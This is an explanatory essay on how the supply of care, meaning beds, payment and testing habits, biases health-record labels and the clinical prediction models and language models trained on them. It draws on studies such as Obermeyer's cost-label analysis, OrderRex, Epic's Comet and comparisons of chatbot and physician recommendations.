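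Some of the odd predictors may be medically related to stroke. A fall can be the first sign of an unrecognised stroke, so accidental injury could be a sensible predictor. The paper is a short illustration and does not measure how much of each association comes from use of care, but it's hard to think of another explanation for colon-cancer screening.

### How hard doctors look

If the amount of care affects diagnoses, a person should receive more diagnoses after moving to a region that provides more care. Song, Skinner and colleagues (2010), in *Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices*, tested this on 51,914 Medicare patients who moved between 2001 and 2003. They sorted regions into five groups by end-of-life spending, as Fisher had, and counted how many of nine serious chronic conditions appeared in each mover's insurance claims.

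Everyone's number of diagnoses went up, since the patients were getting older and doctors everywhere were diagnosing more. Among people who started in the least intensive group of regions, the average number of diagnoses rose by 61.7 percent for those who moved within that group and by 100.8 percent for those who moved to a more intensive one. The people who moved to a more intensive group had not been sicker beforehand, averaging 0.55 diagnosed conditions in the year before the move, compared with 0.59 for the others.

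More intensive regions may find illness that other regions miss, which would make their records better. But Health Imaging's *Higher intensity practice regions = more testing; no survival impact* reports that people who moved to these regions had no apparent survival advantage, so the extra diagnoses did not seem to help them live longer.

Gilbert Welch and colleagues (2011) compared diagnoses across regions using the records of 5.2 million Medicare patients. The average number of serious chronic conditions diagnosed per person ranged from 0.58 in Grand Junction, Colorado, to 1.23 in Miami. Among patients with exactly one diagnosed condition, 51 per thousand died within the year in the regions that diagnosed least, and 38 per thousand in the regions that diagnosed most. For patients with three conditions, the figures were 168 and 137.

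Good treatment in the high-diagnosis regions could produce this pattern, but so could labelling healthier people as ill. For example, two regions might each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 are clearly ill. Within a year, 10 of the clearly ill people and 9 of the other 900 die in each region. Doctors in the first region diagnose only the 100 who are clearly ill, so 10 percent of their diagnosed patients die. Doctors in the second region also diagnose 100 mild cases, including 2 of the 9 other people who die, so 12 of their 200 diagnosed patients die, or 6 percent. The second region looks better at treating the disease, although 19 people die in each.

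If the second explanation is right, total mortality should also be about the same in both kinds of region. HealthExec's *Regions with more chronic conditions diagnoses have lower death rates* reports that Welch's team found little relationship between diagnosis and mortality across whole populations, though the team accepts that unrecorded differences between regions could have affected the results.

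Payment may account for part of the pattern. PNHP's *Lowering mortality by adding more diagnoses (a game)* (2011), a commentary from an American group that campaigns for public health insurance, attributes it to upcoding, which means recording more conditions, or more serious ones, to be paid more. But upcoding alone would not explain why the patients who moved in Song and colleagues' study also had more laboratory tests and scans. Their new doctors seem to have both looked harder for illness and recorded more of it.

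### Correcting the risk score

These differences carry over into risk scores, which combine a person's recorded conditions into one number. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* explains that Medicare's score uses one year's conditions to predict the next year's spending. Medicare pays private plans more for members with higher scores, and researchers use the same score to adjust for illness when they compare hospitals or treatments. Song and colleagues found that each step up in regional intensity added about 5.9 percent to a mover's score. Adjusting for this score will therefore make patients in intensive regions look sicker than they are, and some of their extra care look justified.

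In 2013, Wennberg and colleagues proposed correcting scores for how often people in a region see doctors. In *Adjusting Risk Adjustment* (2017), Finkelstein, Gentzkow, Hull and Williams applied the movers design to the scores. The jump in people's scores when they move to a region measures how readily doctors there diagnose, and one can then subtract that amount from every resident's score.

This correction is a reasonable way to compare regions, but it helps much less when a model is used to treat individuals. If doctors in Grand Junction have missed a woman's kidney disease, the correction slightly raises her score and those of all her neighbours, but it can't add the disease to her record. In Miami, it lowers the score of a man with severe heart failure as much as it lowers the score of a man whose doctor recorded a borderline case.

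Other researchers use blunter remedies. *Evaluation of Low-Value Services Across Major Medicare Advantage Insurers and Traditional Medicare* cuts the score of every member of a private plan by 11 percent to offset the plans' more generous coding, which earlier studies had estimated at 6 to 16 percent. *Spending Changes After Moving to Areas With Greater ACO Participation* leaves the scores out of its main analysis because accountable care organisations (ACOs), groups of doctors and hospitals that share in any savings they make, probably change the scores.

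### When a doctor orders a test

Unlike a diagnosis, a laboratory result is produced by a machine, but somebody still has to order the test, and the order itself carries information. Denis Agniel, Isaac Kohane and Griffin Weber studied 272 common laboratory tests in the records of about 670,000 patients at two Boston hospitals (*Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, 2018). For 233 of the tests, knowing only whether a doctor had ordered the test helped predict whether the patient would be alive three years later.

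They then compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's last test of the same kind. Of the 174 tests they could compare, timing was the more accurate predictor for 118. A blood count at three in the morning was usually ordered because someone was too worried to wait, while one at ten on a Tuesday morning may be part of a yearly check-up.

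Much of this information is about the patient. A worried doctor has often seen something, such as grey skin or confusion, that appears nowhere else in the record, so a model that uses timing may predict very well. But timing also depends on how the hospital runs. If a ward starts drawing everyone's blood at four in the morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds, a test at that hour is no longer a sign that a doctor was worried, and a model trained before the change will overestimate the danger to every patient on the ward. A model meant to warn doctors will also often flag patients they were already worried about.

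### Cost as a proxy for need

The best-documented case of a faulty label involves cost. Many American health systems run programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are scarce, so the systems buy software that scores patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined the scores that one widely used product gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 percent for its programme and asked family doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

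The software did not use race as an input. Yet at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse-controlled diabetes than White patients with the same score. These measurements matter because a gap in diagnoses alone might have come from differences in how diagnoses were recorded.

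The software predicted patients' medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients averaged $35,541 in costs and White patients $34,059. A developer who checked predictions against costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Black patients were therefore often sicker than White patients with the same predicted costs.

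Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, expresses the problem in symbols. Let *Y*\* be the quantity that the developer wants, here the patient's health risk, and *Ỹ* the label used in its place. The label can be right on average,

E[*Ỹ*] = E[*Y*\*]

while it is too low for one group and too high for another:

E[*Ỹ* − *Y*\* | Black] < 0 and E[*Ỹ* − *Y*\* | White] > 0

Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this if the other inputs allow a model to predict race.

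All of these patients had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the gap in costs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that possible causes include barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and jobs that are hard to leave, as well as distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Only some of these count as supply, but all of them make cost a poorer measure of need, as supply does. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus observe that treatment people cannot get is by definition cheaper, in a comment that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint beside the study in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

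To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs. The first predicted total cost, and 14.1 percent of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black. The second predicted only avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the share rose to 21.0 percent. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year, and the share was 26.7 percent. Changing the label had little effect on accuracy. The patients whom the third model ranked highest accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs and 14.8 percent of active chronic conditions, compared with 16.5 percent and 10.5 percent for the first model.

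The study's most quoted figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent in the Black share of patients above the cutoff, comes from a separate simulation, and no retrained model achieved it. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, and the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

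Doctors had the chance to correct the scores but hardly did. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2 percent Black. That share would have been 18.3 percent if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9 percent if those with the worst predicted health among them had been chosen.

The new label is clearly better, but it is still a count of diagnoses, so it depends on how thoroughly doctors look for illness. If they miss more illness in Black patients, even the third model ranks those patients too low. The count also measures how sick patients are rather than how much the programme would help them. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that health systems assume the patients with the greatest care needs will gain most from the programme, but none of the three labels tests that assumption.

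Rural patients face a similar problem, with a more obvious cause in the shortage of hospitals and doctors. *Unfairness toward rural beneficiaries in Medicare's hierarchical conditions categories score* reports that Medicare's risk score overpredicts rural patients' spending and underpredicts their risk of death. A developer who corrected only the spending error would lower the scores of people whose risk of death is already underpredicted.

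### Triage levels and length of stay

Some labels that sound clinical are partly counts of resources. Many emergency departments sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. A nurse gives level 1 to a patient who needs a life-saving intervention at once, and level 2 to one who is too ill or at too much risk to wait. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resources the department will use, such as blood tests, X-rays or intravenous drugs. Two or more kinds mean level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5. (Dangerous vital signs can move a patient from level 3 to level 2.)

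A woman with a twisted ankle is a level 4 in a department that X-rays every ankle, but she may be a level 5 in one that examines the ankle first and X-rays only the suspicious ones. Under the index's guidance, nurses go by what is customary in emergency departments generally. This should reduce such differences, but nurses learn what is customary mainly from the departments where they work. The levels are useful for their intended purpose, directing patients through a department. However, a model trained to predict them will learn something about illness from levels 1 and 2 and a good deal about testing habits from levels 3 to 5.

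Length of stay reflects the patient's condition even less directly. Suppose the man with heart failure is well enough to leave on Tuesday but cannot manage at home, and the nearest nursing facility has no place until Friday. The hospital will record three more days than his condition required. An insurer that takes two days to approve the transfer also lengthens the stay. Traditional Medicare ordinarily pays for a nursing facility only after three days as a hospital inpatient, which gives a doctor a reason to keep a patient who could have left on the second day. The stays of more than 24 hours in the crowded Thai emergency department also reflected a shortage of beds more than how ill the patients were.

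A hospital could record the day a patient was medically ready to leave and train a model on that. Readiness is still a doctor's judgement, but it doesn't depend on whether a nursing facility has a free bed.

### Patients whom nobody tested

Some patients have no label. A data set has "selective labels" when it contains outcomes only for the people an expert chose to test or treat. The table describes 1,000 imaginary patients who might have a blocked heart artery. Some have typical symptoms, such as crushing chest pain, and the rest have unusual ones, such as nausea or tiredness.

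| Symptoms | Tested? | Patients | True blockages | Blockages on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Yes | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Typical | No | 100 | 5 | Unknown |
| Unusual | Yes | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Unusual | No | 680 | 34 | Unknown |

The true rate of blockage is 15 percent among patients with typical symptoms (45 of 300) and 6 percent among those with unusual symptoms (42 of 700). A developer cannot see these rates and has to choose how to handle the missing labels.

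One option is to train the model only on tested patients. Their records show blockages in 20 percent of those with typical symptoms and 40 percent of those with unusual ones, so the model wrongly rates patients with unusual symptoms as more likely to have a blockage. Doctors tested very few patients with unusual symptoms and presumably chose the ones who looked worst.

The other option is to count every untested patient as healthy. The estimated risk is then 13.3 percent for typical symptoms, which is close to the truth, but only 1.1 percent for unusual symptoms, less than a fifth of the real figure. A department that relied on this model would keep missing the same 34 people.

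Testing capacity affects both estimates, even when patients' health stays the same. Suppose the hospital buys more testing equipment, tests another 200 of the patients with unusual symptoms, chosen at random, and finds 10 more blockages. The estimate from tested patients falls from 40 to about 8 percent, and the estimate that counts untested patients as healthy rises from 1.1 to 2.6 percent.

Researchers can recover some of the missing labels by checking what happened later. In their study of heart-attack testing, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used test results for the patients whom doctors had tested, and looked for later signs of a missed heart attack in the others. In *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, Philip and Ozkaya (2024) used later records from Florida to find strokes that the first doctor had missed. They found that doctors missed strokes about twice as often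 in Black patients as in others, mostly because they tested Black patients less.

This only works for illnesses that eventually become apparent, and only if the patient returns to care or dies and someone records the cause correctly. A person who recovers at home from a mild heart attack and avoids doctors afterwards will still count as healthy. The strokes missing from the first example were also in people who seldom use care.

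### Which labels are least exposed to supply?

The table ranks common labels from the most to the least exposed.

| Label | How supply affects it |
|---|---|
| Admission, length of stay, lower triage levels | The label is itself a use of beds, staff or tests |
| Cost | It adds up many such uses, at prices that insurers and governments influence |
| Diagnosis | The patient must seek care, and a doctor must look for the illness and record it |
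| Test result | Supply affects who has a result, but usually not the result itself |
| Death within a fixed period, from a national register | Supply affects it only through the care that the patient received |

The order is rough, since a diagnosis of a broken hip is less affected by supply than the result of a genetic test that only a few clinics offer. The source of data on deaths also matters. A hospital's own files include only deaths in the hospital, so the count falls if a hospice opens nearby and takes dying patients. A national register counts deaths wherever they occur.

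A label that supply barely affects can still be the wrong one to learn from. Death, for example, is a poor measure of who needs a knee replacement, because few people have the operation in order to live longer. Deaths are also hard to predict, even in serious illness. Autor presents a study of Medicare patients in which only about 10 percent of those who died within a year had a predicted risk of death above one half at the start of that year.

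Treatment also changes who dies. Suppose one group of heart-failure patients has a 20 percent risk of dying if sent home and a 10 percent risk if admitted, while a second group has a 12 percent risk either way. A hospital with enough beds admits the first group and sends the second home. Its records show death rates of 10 and 12 percent, so a model trained on them ranks the second group as more urgent. If the hospital then gave its beds to the patients ranked most urgent, it would admit the second group, who gain nothing from admission, and send home the first, whose risk would double. At a hospital with no free beds, 20 percent of the first group would have died, and a model trained the same way would have ranked that group as more urgent.

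## What have models trained on hospital records turned out to learn?

Models trained on hospital records are good at predicting what doctors will do next, and experiments suggest that much of their skill at predicting death or readmission can come from the same patterns in doctors' behavior. In 2015, a Stanford system learned doctors' habits by counting the orders they placed. The newest models were trained on the records of more than 100 million patients and can generate a patient's whole future medical record, but researchers still judge them mainly by how well their output matches what hospitals recorded.

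### A recommender for medical orders

As an intern at Stanford Hospital, Jonathan Chen sometimes admitted patients with rare conditions and did not know what to order for them. According to Stanford FSI's *Could OrderRex become the Amazon of EMRs?*, he wanted to look up how an experienced doctor had treated a similar patient, then wondered why he should read only one chart when a computer could go through the last thousand. He and his colleagues built OrderRex, which suggests tests, drugs and scans much as an online shop suggests products.

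They used one year of Stanford's records, with more than 18,000 patients and 5.4 million items such as orders, laboratory results and diagnoses. As Atlas of Science's *OrderRex* explains, the program counts how often items occur together, for example how often a patient gets a chest X-ray within an hour of a heart tracing. For a patient whose record contains item *A*, it can then estimate the chance of order *B* as

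*P*(*B* | *A*) = *N*(*A* and *B*) / *N*(*A*)

where *N* is a number of earlier patients. Ranking orders by this chance favours whatever doctors order for everybody, so the program can also rank them by how strongly they are associated with *A*. Suppose doctors order a blood count for 90 percent of patients, whether or not they have pneumonia, and a certain antibiotic for 40 percent of pneumonia patients but only 2 percent of others. For a new pneumonia patient, the blood count has the higher chance and the antibiotic the stronger association. Neither ranking uses any information about whether the earlier patients got better.

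The researchers tested the program on the first four hours of other patients' records, roughly their time in the emergency room. They compared its top ten suggestions with what doctors ordered over the next 24 hours. About 38 percent of the suggestions matched an order, compared with 33 percent for a fixed list of the hospital's most common orders. A match means only that a doctor placed the order, whether or not the patient needed it.

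Death is also an event on a patient's timeline, so the same counts can predict it. Using data from the first day in hospital, OrderRex predicted death within 30 days with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.84. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Only the order of the risks matters, so doubling every patient's risk would not change the AUC.

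In the subtitle of *Data-Mining Electronic Medical Records for Clinical Order Recommendations*, Chen and Altman (2015) ask whether such recommendations are "wisdom of the crowd or tyranny of the mob". Chen told Stanford FSI that his approach assumes "all practicing doctors are already trying to make our best-guess decision" to improve patients' outcomes.

That is probably true of nearly all of them, but a doctor with a full ward is also making a best guess, and the program records only the result. OrderRex's crowd also worked in a single hospital, so pooling their orders could not average out the effects of the beds, contracts and customs they shared. The researchers reply that the realistic alternative is a doctor relying on individual experience. For a junior doctor alone at night with an unfamiliar disease, the crowd may well be the better guide.

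### How quickly the lessons went out of date

What OrderRex learned should have stayed useful for years if it was mostly about disease. *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions* (Chen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2016) compared the orders most strongly associated with each common admission diagnosis at Stanford in 2009 and in 2012. It scored the similarity of the two lists from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), with more weight on the top of the list. Admissions for chemotherapy scored 0.67, heart failure 0.40, pneumonia 0.35 and joint pain 0.29. In general, orders changed least for planned procedures and most for vague symptoms.

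Some of this drift in practice had causes other than the discretion behind Wennberg's pattern. In 2009 swine flu was spreading, so doctors tested pneumonia patients for influenza, isolated them and gave them antiviral drugs. By 2012 they were mostly giving antibiotics, because patients' needs had changed. For joint pain, the typical orders went from investigating arthritis to giving strong painkillers, along with laxatives for the side effects. Requests for an orthopaedic consultation also became more prominent, and Chen and colleagues think this may be because these patients had moved from surgical to medical teams. That kind of reorganisation would change the orders even if patients' conditions stayed the same, although the patients admitted under "joint pain" may have changed too.

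The researchers then used records from different years to predict doctors' orders in 2013.

| Training records | Patients | AUC | Top ten suggestions that matched an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10,727 | 0.888 | 29.8% |
| 2012 | 12,503 | 0.922 | 36.8% |
| 2009–2012 | 34,812 | 0.919 | 35.4% |

Adding three older years of records nearly tripled the number of patients but made the predictions slightly worse. In a related analysis, the Stanford group found that one month of records from 2012 predicted 2013 orders better than all the records from 2009. Older records helped only when the researchers gave them less weight, halving it for about every four months of age.

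Human physiology did not change between 2009 and 2012, so the program must have learned much about how one hospital worked at one time. About a third of the clinicians who placed orders left each year, and the hospital replaced some tests with newer versions. Training on recent records is sensible for predicting orders, but it only makes the program imitate more current practice. If a hospital opened a new ward and began admitting milder cases, a program trained on recent records would learn the lower threshold for admission sooner. Chen and colleagues say that their results give no assurance that common orders reflect good decisions.

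### What doctors did with the suggestions

In *OrderRex clinical user testing*, Kumar, Aikens and colleagues (2020) asked 43 physicians to treat five simulated patients each. OrderRex offered suggestions for three of the five, chosen at random. A panel of doctors graded each order from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate).

OrderRex's suggestions made no clear difference to the quality of physicians' orders. The average score per order was 0.11 points lower with OrderRex (margin of error from about 0.4 lower to 0.2 higher). But physicians placed about 9 percent more orders with it, and the median was 16 per case instead of 15. They used the suggestions in 127 of the 129 cases where OrderRex offered them, and nearly all said they would find the system useful in their work.

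This is mildly reassuring about safety, but the trial could hardly have detected supply-driven suggestions. The simulated patients had emergencies such as bacterial meningitis, a blood clot in the lung and bleeding from veins in the gullet, which have fairly clear treatment guidelines. Beds, fees and habit influence care most where there are no such guidelines. The grading also penalised unnecessary care only lightly. In one of the five cases no order had a negative score, and in another only one did, so a physician could order many unnecessary tests in those cases and lose few points. The four graders, including Chen, had also written the cases.

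Kumar and colleagues warn that such a system may lead physicians to follow "common, but not necessarily good" practices, and that one more order per case could become expensive across a health system. In earlier work, the Stanford group had tried learning only from clinicians whose patients died less often than expected.

### Predicting death from the bill

OrderRex predicted death from a mixture of doctors' orders, test results and diagnoses, so its accuracy does not show how much the orders contributed. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a much larger scale, using 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. Its models used the items each hospital billed for on the first day, along with basic facts such as age, type of insurance and where the patient had come from. They used no test results,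 vital signs or doctors' notes.

A first-day bill can still reveal what a doctor suspected. The researchers print one that lists a heart tracing, two troponin tests, aspirin, the blood thinner heparin and a room with a heart monitor. Anyone with medical training would guess that the doctor suspected a heart attack.

The researchers compared their results with the best published figures for models that had used complete electronic records.

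| Outcome | AUC from billed actions | AUC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

According to *Behind the paper*, the researchers' own summary, the billing models used about 120 pieces of information per patient and the full-record models about 217,000. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that current models largely "look over the shoulders" of clinicians, meaning that they express a doctor's existing suspicion as a number.

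How close the two sets of results are depends on the measure. For predicting death, the billing model achieves most of the full-record model's improvement over guessing, 0.39 out of 0.45. But it ranks the wrong patient higher in 11 of every 100 pairs, more than twice as many as the 5 for the full-record model. The extra information is worth having if the purpose is to find patients in danger.

The comparison is also rough, because the models made predictions for different patients. The full-record models came from two hospitals, were tuned separately for each, and had a complete 24 hours of data. A billing model might have only half an hour of data for someone who arrived at 11.30 at night. These differences probably make the bills look less informative than they are, but the billing models could also learn from about 200 times as many hospital stays.

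More importantly, the experiment shows only that traces of doctors' actions are enough for a fairly accurate prediction. It doesn't show that a model with the full record relies on them. Such a model might reach similar accuracy mainly from blood pressure and laboratory results, since sick patients have both abnormal results and worried doctors. One could test this by removing the doctors' discretionary actions from the full record and measuring how much accuracy fell.

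The researchers' other experiment is suggestive but has the same weakness. They trained one model on all admissions and another only on heart-attack patients, then tested both on heart-attack patients from 2018. The specialised model did better. They think this is because an order is easier to interpret once doctors have settled on a diagnosis. But a specialised model may also do better because heart attacks have their own risk factors.

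A doctor's suspicion, like the timing of blood tests, is information about the patient, so a high predicted risk may be right, and a manager can use it to plan tomorrow's staffing. The prediction is much less useful to the doctor who had the suspicion, and it can even be misleading. If the doctor orders a test for a deadly condition and the result is normal, a model that uses only the order will still predict a high risk.

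The bill doesn't show why the doctor acted, either. A monitored room may mean that the doctor was worried, that such rooms were available, or that the hospital puts everyone with chest pain in one. The type of insurance describes payment. Supply also affects one of the three outcomes, a long stay, so a model predicting it is partly predicting a hospital's later use of beds from its earlier use of tests. The result for deaths is more informative, because a hospital has less influence over who dies than over when patients go home.

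### Models that generate the rest of the record

Since then, researchers have moved from predicting one outcome at a time to generating the whole record. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models from Epic, which makes hospital record software. Comet learned from the records of 118 million patients, which contain 115 billion events such as diagnoses, drug orders, laboratory results and visits. The records came from Cosmos, Epic's research database, which pools data from 310 health systems.

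It works like a language model, except that it predicts the next medical event instead of the next word. Given a patient's history, it generates an event, adds it to the history and repeats the process until it has simulated, say, two years. The simulation involves chance, so the researchers run it many times and count:

estimated risk = simulated futures that contain the event / all simulated futures

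If 15 of 60 simulated futures contain a hospital admission, the estimated risk of admission is 25 percent.

Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks, and on most of them it matched or beat models built for a single task. Its AUC for predicting readmission within 30 days was 0.77, compared with 0.72 for the best specialised model. Its forecasts of how many office visits, emergency visits and admissions a patient would have in the next year were well calibrated, meaning that events it gave a 30 percent chance happened about 30 percent of the time. The largest version had a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and performance was still improving with size on most tasks.

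To predict visits and admissions well, a model has to learn how doctors and hospitals behave. If the man with heart failure from the emergency department lives in a region with plenty of hospital beds, an accurate model should predict more future admissions for him than if he lived in a region with few. The prediction helps a hospital plan its capacity but does not measure how ill he is.

Early diagnosis is the hardest case to interpret. Waxler and colleagues took patients who eventually received one of 18 diagnoses of the liver, pancreas, bile ducts or joints, and checked what Comet would have predicted during the year before. For most of the diseases, Comet gave more than a quarter of patients at least a 10 percent risk of the right diagnosis weeks in advance. It may have detected disease before doctors did, or doctors may have already begun ordering the relevant tests and Comet recognised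 the sequence. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis does not address which explanation is correct.

One of their results does look like a habit copied from doctors. Comet at some point predicted osteoarthritis, or wear of the joints, for most patients with joint disease, whatever their eventual diagnosis. The researchers think this is partly because osteoarthritis is common and partly because doctors' early diagnoses of joint pain are often wrong or imprecise.

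A model trained on hospital records can also look better than it is simply by repeating old diagnoses, because chronic diseases reappear in the record visit after visit. In *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the records of about 1.29 million patients of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, to predict everything that would appear at a patient's next visit. To account for the repetition, they measured the share of correctly identified patients whom the model had flagged by the time the diagnosis first appeared. When they trained the model to put less weight on repeated items, that share rose but the usual accuracy scores fell, so choosing a model by those scores alone would have favored the one that was worse at anticipating disease.

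Their test for dementia also partly addresses the question that Comet's early diagnoses leave open. They excluded patients who were diagnosed within a year of the prediction, so the model had less chance to benefit from an investigation already under way. It still reached an AUC of 0.81 for diagnoses within two years. This is reasonable evidence that records contain early signs of dementia as well as signs of doctors looking for it. But the label was still a recorded diagnosis or drug, so people whose dementia went unnoticed counted as healthy.

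The field has kept growing. *TWICE* (2026) introduces a model of intensive-care patients and surveys other models, including one trained on data from 400,000 participants in the UK Biobank study and one that uses more than 200 million records from a single Japanese hospital to simulate each patient's next seven days. Epic now calls its models Curiosity, and *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026) covers both children and adults. Fierce Healthcare reports that Epic is building Curiosity to forecast outcomes such as readmission and stroke (*Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*).

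According to *TWICE*, researchers judge these models mainly by whether they predict outcomes, predict the next event, and generate records that resemble real ones. A model that had learned a hospital's admission habits perfectly would do well on all three. These measures cannot show whether a model has learned about disease or about care, because real records reflect both.

In *Medical world models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) review systems that simulate patients' futures. They explain that a recorded future mixes the progress of disease with access to care, coding practice, how closely staff monitor the patient, and clinicians' behaviour. In their view, a useful simulator has to separate, as far as possible, changes in the patient from changes in what the hospital observes and records.

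The mixture matters most when someone uses a simulator to choose a treatment. A doctor might simulate one set of futures in which the man with heart failure goes to the ward and another in which he goes home. If doctors have mostly sent milder cases home, the futures at home will tend to look better, even if the ward would help him more. NEJM AI's *Epic's Approach to AI with Seth Hain* (2026) reports that Hain, one of the researchers behind Comet, favours caution in using such models for clinical interventions and thinks it essential to understand causes as well as correlations.

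### Moving a model to another hospital

One way to separate what a model learned about disease from what it learned about care is to test it at a hospital where patients are similar but beds, payment or customs differ. Only what it learned about disease should still hold there. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that developers have to retrain models for new hospitals because doctors behave differently from one hospital to another, while the biology of disease is largely the same everywhere. Stanford's comparison of old and new records is a similar test across years instead of hospitals.

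Suppose that 4 in every 100 emergency patients at each of two hospitals have a heart attack, and that doctors at both order a troponin test for all four. The first hospital has a fast laboratory and tests 40 patients in every 100, while the second tests only 10. A tested patient then has a 10 percent chance of a heart attack at the first hospital and a 40 percent chance at the second. A model trained on the second hospital's orders would overestimate the risk of every tested patient at the first by a factor of four.

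This would not show up in the AUC at the first hospital. The model ranks tested patients above untested ones whether it gives them a risk of 10 or 40 percent, so its AUC is about 0.81 either way. A useful test of whether the model transfers would therefore have to check the predicted risks themselves and compare hospitals with similar patients but different capacity or payment. Training on more hospitals does not remove the need for this test. If trained on equal numbers of patients from both hospitals, the model would give every tested patient a 16 percent risk, which is too high at one and too low at the other. Comet's records come from 310 health systems, but Waxler and colleagues report average results and leave performance within particular groups of patients to future work.

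## Do language models repeat the care habits in their training data?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text. In most comparisons, the models recommend more tests, visits and admissions than doctors do. In one study of preventive care, their priorities closely matched doctors' priorities, including a tendency to neglect diet and exercise. Both results would be expected if the models had learned supply-driven habits, but the extra care has several other plausible causes, and most of these studies cannot show which is responsible.

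### How supply could reach a language model

Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) explain in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* that human values influence a language model at every stage, from the choice of training text to users' instructions. The supply of care can also influence the model at each of these stages.

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from the internet and other sources, including medical textbooks, guidelines and case reports. Authors at well-equipped hospitals may advise a scan for every patient with a certain complaint because they have never had to do without a scanner. A doctor who sends a patient home because the ward is full is unlikely to publish an article about it, so medical writing probably describes care as it would be with enough beds. If the developer adds real hospital notes, the model also learns from the decisions in them,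 much as Comet does.

The next step is fine-tuning, in which people write example answers for the model to copy and others rank the answers it produces. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these rankings, and the developer then trains the language model to score well on it. OpenAI needed only about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4. When the raters are clinicians, their idea of normal care comes from the places where they have worked. An American doctor might mark down an answer that sends the man with heart failure home, while a doctor from the crowded Thai hospital might prefer it.

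Finally, whoever deploys the model can give it standing instructions that the patient never sees. A hospital could tell it to refer patients to the hospital's own clinics, and an insurer could tell it to suggest the cheapest option first. Such instructions could make the advice supply-driven even if the training data were perfect.

### How much care models recommend

In *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (2024), Williams, Miao and colleagues ran an early large test of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. They gave the models the patient history and physical examination from doctors' notes on emergency visits in San Francisco, and asked whether the patient should be admitted, needed a scan or X-ray, or needed antibiotics. For each question they used 10,000 visits, and in half of them the patient had received the care in question.

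GPT-4-turbo recommended admission for almost all of the 5,000 patients the hospital had admitted, but also for 3,778 of the 5,000 it had sent home. When the researchers told it to suggest admission only if absolutely required, it still recommended admitting 2,982 of them. It made the opposite error with antibiotics, suggesting them for only 675 of the 5,000 patients who had not received them and failing to suggest them for 1,851 of the 5,000 who had. This may be because medical writers have warned against unnecessary antibiotics for decades and have written much less about unnecessary admissions.

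The study counted the hospital's own decision as the right answer, as did the New York comparison of a model with triage nurses. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the hospital's decision may not have been the best care, and that available resources and patients' preferences influence such decisions.

Comparing models with doctors who answer the same written questions avoids some of this problem, because those doctors have no beds to fill and earn no fee for an admission. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and five language models to decide, for each case, whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should see a clinician in person, and whether to use a resource such as a blood test or a referral. The study treated the majority view of three physicians as correct.

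The researchers distinguish two kinds of error. Harm means wrongly recommending or withholding care, and overburden means stepping up care unnecessarily. On all three decisions, most of the models had higher overburden rates than the physicians. Overall accuracy did not show this difference. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, agreed with the majority 91.7 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for individual physicians.

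The models' accuracy also depended on how the patient wrote. When the researchers reworded cases in more emotional or colloquial language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. To check that the rewording had not changed the medical facts, they looked only at cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Most of the models still lost accuracy, by up to 14 points when averaged across the rewordings, while the physicians' accuracy barely changed.

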